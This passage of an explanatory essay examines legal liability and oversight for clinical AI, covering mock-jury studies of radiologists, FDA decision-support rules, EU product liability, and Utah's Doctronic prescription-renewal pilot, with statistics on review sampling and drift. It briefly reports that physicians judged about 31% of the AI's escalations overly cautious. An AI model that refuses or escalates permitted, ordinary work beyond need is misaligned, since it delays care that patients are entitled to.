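With so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether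 the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows Brown University's reported results for the brain bleed case.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
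| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Far more people blamed the radiologist for the same mistake when the software had been right. The gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that an AI's wrong all-clear alone protects a radiologist. Fewer people blamed her when they knew the software's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

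Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people that used the same brain bleed but varied how the radiologist worked. She read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

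This also gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists answer before the machine. But the second reading in this story did not help the patient, so a hospital could make its radiologists easier to defend by adding a quick second look that catches nothing. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

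### Mock verdicts on treatment advice

Following AI advice also seems to protect doctors who are choosing a treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed 2,000 US adults, who judged physicians less harshly for giving standard care and for accepting the AI's advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely on medical experts. All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

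| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest score, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

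All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, they gave similar ratings to the doctor who accepted it and the doctor who rejected it. Participants were therefore more lenient than courts would be under traditional negligence rules, where a doctor who follows bad non-standard advice risks liability.

Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, so even the lowest-rated decision seemed more reasonable than not. This differs from the brain-bleed experiments, perhaps because people see choosing a dose as a matter of judgement but missing a bleed as a plain mistake. The results come from a single cancer case, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

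### Why agreeing can be the safer choice for the clinician

Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He said patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist would have cleared, and 4 of them show a bleed. If she clears all 100, she misses 4 bleeds, and each patient's lawyer can point to the software's warning. If she follows the software, 96 patients without a bleed have an unnecessary follow-up scan, and hardly any of them will sue.

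The better medical choice depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary scan. If a missed bleed is 20 times as bad, clearing all 100 does less harm (80 against 96). If it is 30 times as bad, following the software does less harm (96 against 120). In both cases, the radiologist's legal risk is lower if she follows the software.

The pressure is weaker when the software clears a scan that looks suspicious to her. Ordering another test exposes her to little legal risk, and if she accepts a wrong all-clear, half the mock jurors would still blame her. The main danger is therefore that she will act on false alarms she would otherwise have dismissed.

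These experiments measured what the public thinks of doctors and did not test whether doctors change their behaviour as a result. But hospital lawyers and malpractice insurers can pass the pressure on to doctors through their policies. A hospital can reduce that pressure by recording how often the software's alarms are false and letting radiologists note why they dismissed one. A jury can then see that dismissing a particular alarm was an ordinary decision.

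### How US device law depends on the reviewer

The reviewer also affects whether the FDA regulates the software at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
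- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently check the basis for its recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Under the first condition, software for reading mammograms or brain scans is a device, even if a radiologist carefully checks its results. The last condition matters for software that works from patient records, such as a program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it works and how well it performed in tests. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient data.

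Software for urgent decisions does not meet the last condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act quickly. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, most sepsis alerts would remain devices.

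The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

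A more basic weakness is that the exemption depends on whether the software is designed to let a clinician check its reasoning, not whether the clinician does. A clinician with 90 seconds per patient may never check it, yet the developer can still avoid FDA review. The clinic then has no FDA assessment to rely on, so it needs to do more testing of its own.

### A maker that accepts liability

Software that diagnoses patients without a clinician needs FDA authorisation. The best-known example is LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which detects eye disease caused by diabetes and was authorised in 2018. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a robotic camera, and the software produces a diagnosis on the spot. It refers patients to an eye specialist only if it finds disease. Patients without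 detected disease should be tested again in 12 months (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*).

This is the fourth case above, in which no clinician checks the software's all-clear. At the 87.2% sensitivity measured in the 900-person trial described earlier, the software would wrongly clear about 128 of every 1,000 patients who have the disease.

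Digital Diagnostics says it accepts liability for the output of its diagnostic software. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, says the company has been "advocating for and practicing" this for years. It also carries malpractice insurance for the product. This arrangement makes sense because the clinic's doctor did not make the diagnosis and may not be trained to make it, while the company can test the software and correct its faults.

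Abràmoff's statement does not specify how much the company would pay or what it excludes, so a clinic has to find these terms in its contract. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, write that developers may limit their total liability to a hospital, or require the hospital to cover the cost when its own staff are at fault. The clinic may therefore have to pay if a nurse takes a blurred photograph or if it never sends a referral that the software recommended. The clinic should also check whether the promise covers legal costs and patients outside the authorised group.

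The contract divides the cost between the company and the clinic, but the patient can still sue either of them. The promise is worth little if the company goes bankrupt without enough insurance. Utah's pilot of automatic prescription renewals, covered in the next section, also relies on an insurance policy.

### What medical boards and associations say

Professional bodies generally hold clinicians responsible when software advises them and developers responsible when software decides alone. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, said in 2024 guidance that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice.

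The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' association, wants developers of autonomous systems to accept legal liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and to insure against them. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*, a consensus paper by eye specialists, reports this position and adds that a developer's liability should increase with the software's autonomy.

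The American College of Radiology's 2022 blog post *Who Is Responsible and Liable* said that responsibility remained with the radiologist because no diagnostic radiology software had US clearance to work alone. It left open what should happen if that changed.

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

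The AMA and the medical boards have an interest in clear rules, and the AMA also has an interest in protecting its members from lawsuits. Their division of responsibility works well when a clinician reads every case or none. Triage is harder because the radiologist may not know which cases the software has removed from her list. Under the same principle, she would be responsible for the cases she read, the developer for those nobody read, and the hospital for choosing the cut-off for removing cases.

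### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives patients a stronger claim against developers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so a patient may first have to find out when the software came onto the market.

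The reformed EU Product Liability Directive covers stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). It treats an AI developer as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024).

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), a patient who sues a software developer must prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that the developer was careless. If he can show that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

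The software may still be too complex for a patient to prove his case. If he faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A wrong answer alone does not make it defective. If a developer truthfully says that its eye test finds 87% of disease, a patient whose disease it misses may have no claim. A patient over 70 has a much stronger case if the test finds only 60% of disease in that age group and the developer never disclosed this. In most circumstances, a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

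The directive also weakens a developer's argument that a reviewer should have caught the error. If defective software and a radiologist's mistake together harm a patient, the mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the radiologist or the hospital. Negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals still depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed common rules for fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

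### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person nominally in charge of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, but whereas that part protects the people inside, the person protects the system and the organisations behind it.

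One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made fatal mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little experience of flying without it.

A radiologist can be in a similar position if her hospital gives her 40 seconds per scan and software that is usually right. If she misses a bleed, the record shows her name and decision but not the manager who set the workload. Participants in the mock-jury experiments likewise judged only the radiologist, and they might have blamed her less if they could also have blamed the hospital or the developer.

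Defenders of clinical review argue that a named clinician can order another scan, call the patient back and explain what happened, whereas a developer has never met the patient and cannot treat them.

This is a good reason to keep a clinician in charge of a patient's care, but it doesn't mean she should take the blame for everything the software does. If a hospital does not give her the evidence, time and authority to overrule the software, it should name the manager who set the workload or the cut-off as responsible for the resulting errors. It should also tell patients which clinician to contact if they think the software was wrong.

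## How to check a live system and when to reduce review

An organisation that lets software decide alone still has to check whether it decides well, but has less evidence to go on when nobody reads the files. Utah faces this problem in a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI decides whether a prescription renewal is appropriate. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions this way for $4 (Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026)). Such decisions normally need a licensed clinician, but the state has waived some of its rules for the pilot.

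The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The AI compares the label with her prescription history, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate complicated cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

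### Three phases and a disputed quota

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the state and the company signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
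| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

The signed agreement sets a quota of 250 patients in total. However, a spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the same figure. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so a quota for each would mean at least 2,250 checks. The head of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing and may have adopted the stricter quota.

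The sources also conflict over sampling. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, but under the agreement, physicians check every decision in that phase and sampling starts in phase three.

Checking a prescription after it has gone out can reveal an error, but it protects the patient only if someone reaches her before the drug harms her.

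### The first five months

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed new blood tests. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

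For every 1,000 cases, that means 720 recommended renewals. The first physician approved about 655 of these and questioned 65. A second physician approved about 43 of the questioned renewals, leaving 22 that neither physician approved. In the physicians' view, about 87 of the 280 escalations were unnecessary.

Doctronic claims 97% agreement with human doctors. In Fierce Healthcare's account, 97% is the share of recommended renewals that either the first or the second physician approved. Renewals that the first physician approved did not go to a second, who might have questioned some of them. Suppose each physician would question 9% of all renewals, including 3% that both would question. Then at least one physician would approve 97% of renewals, but both would approve only 85%.

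The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, so they had a possible conflict of interest. The state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for a discussion with the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements suggested generally mild risks. That is encouraging, because nobody should expect software to agree with doctors more often than doctors agree with each other. But a decision they agree on can still be wrong, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both physicians could all make the same mistake.

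In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office acknowledged that pharmacy records leave out laboratory results, hospital notes and many diagnoses. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free video appointment, but not require either. Requiring either would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

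Nonalgorithmic reports that the service received 2,317 requests between January and September, but the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier five-month results, so the two figures probably count different things. Some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. A monitoring report that starts with the cases the AI assessed would leave these people out.

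### The request to suspend the pilot

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had told officials in March, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths" (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

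The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and promised not to start phase two until the AI had shown "consistent safety". That is a good answer for phase one, but the board was also worried about what would follow. The American College of Physicians also objected to any renewal that no physician reviews at the time.

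Supporters of the pilot reply that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. The AI office's memo describes doctors covering for colleagues who approve queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests. The office concedes that good data on this are scarce and that missing records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May the AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the slides list revised terms among the pilot's improvements. The insurance still leaves open many of the liability questions in the previous section.

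The board discussed AI with state officials on 18 June, and they have since set up a joint working group. In July the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots, which the state announced on 5 October. One of them, run by August AI, also renews prescriptions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the August AI pilot starts with lower-risk drugs and adds clearer liability terms, better links to medical records and outside evaluation.

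### How many checks are enough

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate a run of 250 correct decisions would happen about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound. When reviewers find no errors, they can quickly estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of checks.

Rare errors are even easier to miss. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, each check has a 0.999 chance of finding nothing, so the chance that all 250 find nothing is 0.999^250, or 78%.

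| Checks with no error found | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 97% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The first row shows why the dispute over Utah's quota matters. If 250 checks were spread evenly over nine drug classes, each class would get about 28. The state would know very little about the AI's renewals of blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a serious bleed. A few hundred renewals also could not establish the claim by Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

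In phase three, the number of checks depends on how many people use the service. If it handles 10,000 renewals a month and physicians check 1,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals. With 500 checks, the chance falls to 39%. The service would make about 10 such errors a month, so the larger sample would still miss about nine.

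Checking a fixed percentage of cases works badly for a small service. A service that completes fewer than 600 renewals in nine months handles fewer than 67 a month, so a 10% sample would be about seven files a month. At that rate, a year of checks would have about a 45% chance of missing an error that affects one renewal in 100. An agreement should therefore set a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage.

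Reviewers can check risky decisions more often than others. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners. Physicians could read all 500, plus 500 chosen at random from the other 9,500. If they find five errors in the first group and one in the second, that one error suggests about 19 among the 9,500. The service therefore probably made about 24 errors that month, a rate of 0.24%. Dividing six errors by 1,000 checks would give 0.6%, which is too high because blood thinners make up half the sample but only 5% of renewals.

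### Measuring the reviewers

These figures assume that reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch only 80%, the chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 error in 1,000 checks falls from 63% to 55%. A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't show how carefully a loan officer or physician reviews each case.

A blind second review can help estimate how many errors physicians miss. A second physician judges a random share of the same files without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first physician's decision. Suppose the first physician finds 20 errors in these files and the second finds 15, including 12 that the first also found. The first physician caught 12 of those 15, which suggests that she catches about 80% of errors. If so, the files contain about 25 errors in total. The two physicians found 23 between them, so they probably both missed about two. This estimate is too optimistic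 if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, because both physicians will tend to miss the same ones.

Utah's second reviews can't reveal errors that the first physician let through, because they covered only the renewals she had questioned.

The other method is to mix test cases with known errors into the normal work. A test file might show a patient on a blood thinner who reports black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, together with a recommendation to renew the prescription. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. The organisation can use the catch rate to adjust its count of real errors for those reviewers missed. If reviewers who catch 80% of errors find eight in a sample, the sample probably contained about ten.

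Seeded cases need some care:

- They should look like ordinary files and be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them.
- Some should contain no error, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.
- The system must block them from reaching a pharmacy or paying out a loan.
- Reviewers should know that the organisation uses such tests, but not which files they are.

Reviewers may still resent planted errors, especially if managers use the scores to punish individuals. Planted errors also cover only mistakes that somebody thought of, so a good score does not prove that reviewers would notice a new kind.

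### Approving some refusals at random

Utah's physicians can look at an escalated case and judge that the AI was too cautious. A lender can't check its refusals this way because of selective labels: it doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But it can approve a small random share of the applications it would otherwise refuse, as the lending section suggested, and track whether those loans are repaid.

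The lender in the earlier calculation earns 100 euros on a good loan, loses 900 on a bad one, and should automatically refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 17.8%. If its model estimates a 20% risk for a group of refused applicants, the lender can test the estimate by granting loans to 480 of them, picked at random over a year. If the estimate is right, 96 default and the lender loses 48,000 euros. If only 60 default, it loses 12,000 euros and learns that the group's true risk is about 12.5% (confidence interval 10% to 16%). The whole interval is below 17.8%, so an analyst should have been reviewing these applicants.

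The main objection is the harm to borrowers, since the lender expects a fifth of them to default. The lender can limit this harm by keeping the loans small, choosing applicants close to the cut-off and collecting leniently. It should leave out anyone who plainly can't afford the repayments, and check that the plan meets its legal duty to assess affordability. A lottery also treats identical applicants differently, which some people will object to, though without it the lender would refuse them all.

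A cheaper alternative is to ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. The bureau's records cover only those who found a loan elsewhere, perhaps on very different terms. Clinics should not copy the random method for risky drugs, because they can't limit the harm as a lender can by keeping the loans small.

### What to track

Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. The company must also report harm to patients, but only harm it becomes aware of. A patient who has a bleed will probably go to a hospital that doesn't know who renewed her prescription. To learn of such cases, somebody has to contact patients afterwards or link the renewals to hospital records.

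| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Type, severity, drug or loan product, and patient or customer group | A low average can hide a high rate in a small group |
| Overrides | Whether later evidence showed the reviewer was right | A second opinion is not proof |
| Time per case | The share of very fast decisions, as well as the average | Some easy cases deserve only a few seconds |
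| Complaints | Cause, outcome and group | People who don't know about an error can't complain |
| Unfinished requests | Where people dropped out, and why | The AI's success rate may leave them out |

Overrides need the most follow-up. When a Utah physician asks for a blood test before approving a renewal, the test result shows whether the request was useful. If 65 requests led to 15 abnormal results, the AI should probably have requested those tests itself. If none were abnormal, the physicians may be delaying treatment for little benefit.

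### When to reduce review

At three minutes each, reviewing 10,000 renewals a month takes 500 hours of physicians' time, while reviewing a 10% sample takes 50. Full review also makes patients wait longer, and some may run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Those are national estimates, and about three months into the pilot, the state said in a status note (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*) that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

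Utah's agreement names the measures for each phase, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. Without them, a company that wants to expand can call almost any result good enough, and a critic can call almost any result too weak. An organisation should therefore set its criteria before it sees the results. Reasonable ones would be:

- The upper bound on serious errors is below a stated limit, separately for each risky class of case.
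- Reviewers caught a stated share of seeded errors, so their clean results mean something.
- No group has a clearly higher error rate, and each group had enough cases to tell.
- People who don't work for the supplier did at least some of the reviews.

The first criterion requires many checks. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000, physicians would need to check about 3,000 renewals and find no serious errors. If they found one, they would need to check about 4,700 in total. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, Doctronic would take almost four years to reach 3,000, but the agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended only once, by up to 12 more. The state would have to accept a higher error limit or find more cases.

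It could also reduce review one drug class at a time. Wrongly renewing vitamin D rarely does much harm, so 250 checks without an error may be enough to justify less review. For blood thinners, the AI office has proposed extra questions about bleeding, an appointment with a physician after about 90 days, and another every six months. A rule like this keeps a person involved where an error would do the most harm, even if the AI's overall record is excellent.

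### When to restore full review

The state can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement contains no figure that would force it to act. Smith's fear that nothing would happen before someone died is a good argument for setting triggers in advance. Some events should restore full review of the affected cases at once:

- a serious injury or a near miss that the AI probably caused;
- a new version of the software, or a change to its cut-offs;
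- a failure in a data source, such as missing pharmacy records;
- a sharp fall in the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

Ordinary errors need a numerical trigger, because a few will always occur. Suppose the organisation tolerates an error rate of 0.2% and checks 1,000 cases a month, so it expects two errors a month. If it restores full review whenever it finds six or more in a month, chance alone will set off this trigger about once in five years. If the true rate rises to 0.5%, the trigger has about a 38% chance of being reached in the first month and 77% within three. A lower trigger would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

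A service also needs enough reviewers to return to full review. If it has cut its physicians' hours from 500 to 50 a month, it can't restore them immediately, so it should plan to suspend automatic decisions until enough people are available.

### How a system drifts without any alarm

Early checks can become outdated even if the software stays the same, because the patients may change. If an advertising campaign attracts older people who take six drugs each, those checks no longer describe the typical case. New medical evidence can also show that a combination of drugs once considered safe is unsafe. If the AI and the reviewers both keep following the old advice, their agreement rate will not change.

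An overall error rate can hide a serious change. Suppose blood thinners make up 5% of renewals and their error rate triples from 1% to 3%, and nothing else changes. The overall rate might rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%, or from two errors to three in a monthly sample of 1,000. This would be easy to miss without counting blood thinner errors separately.

People's behavior also changes over time. Reviewers who rarely find an error may read less carefully and therefore agree with the AI more often, which looks like an improvement in the software. Patients may learn which answers lead to an approval and stop mentioning side effects.

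Some changes are deliberate. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many escalations overly cautious. That may help patients, but the earlier checks would have tested a different version of the system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned in a commentary quoted by TechTarget that suppliers may make significant changes after launch without the scrutiny they faced at the start.

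Doctronic's plan includes a language model that reviews every conversation between the AI and a patient. This could catch problems that a 10% sample would miss, but a reviewing model similar to the first may miss the same errors. Running a fixed set of test patients with known correct answers after every update would also help, because it would show which decisions changed. These tests won't detect a change in the actual patients, so physicians need to keep checking a random sample for as long as the service runs, even in years when they find no problems.
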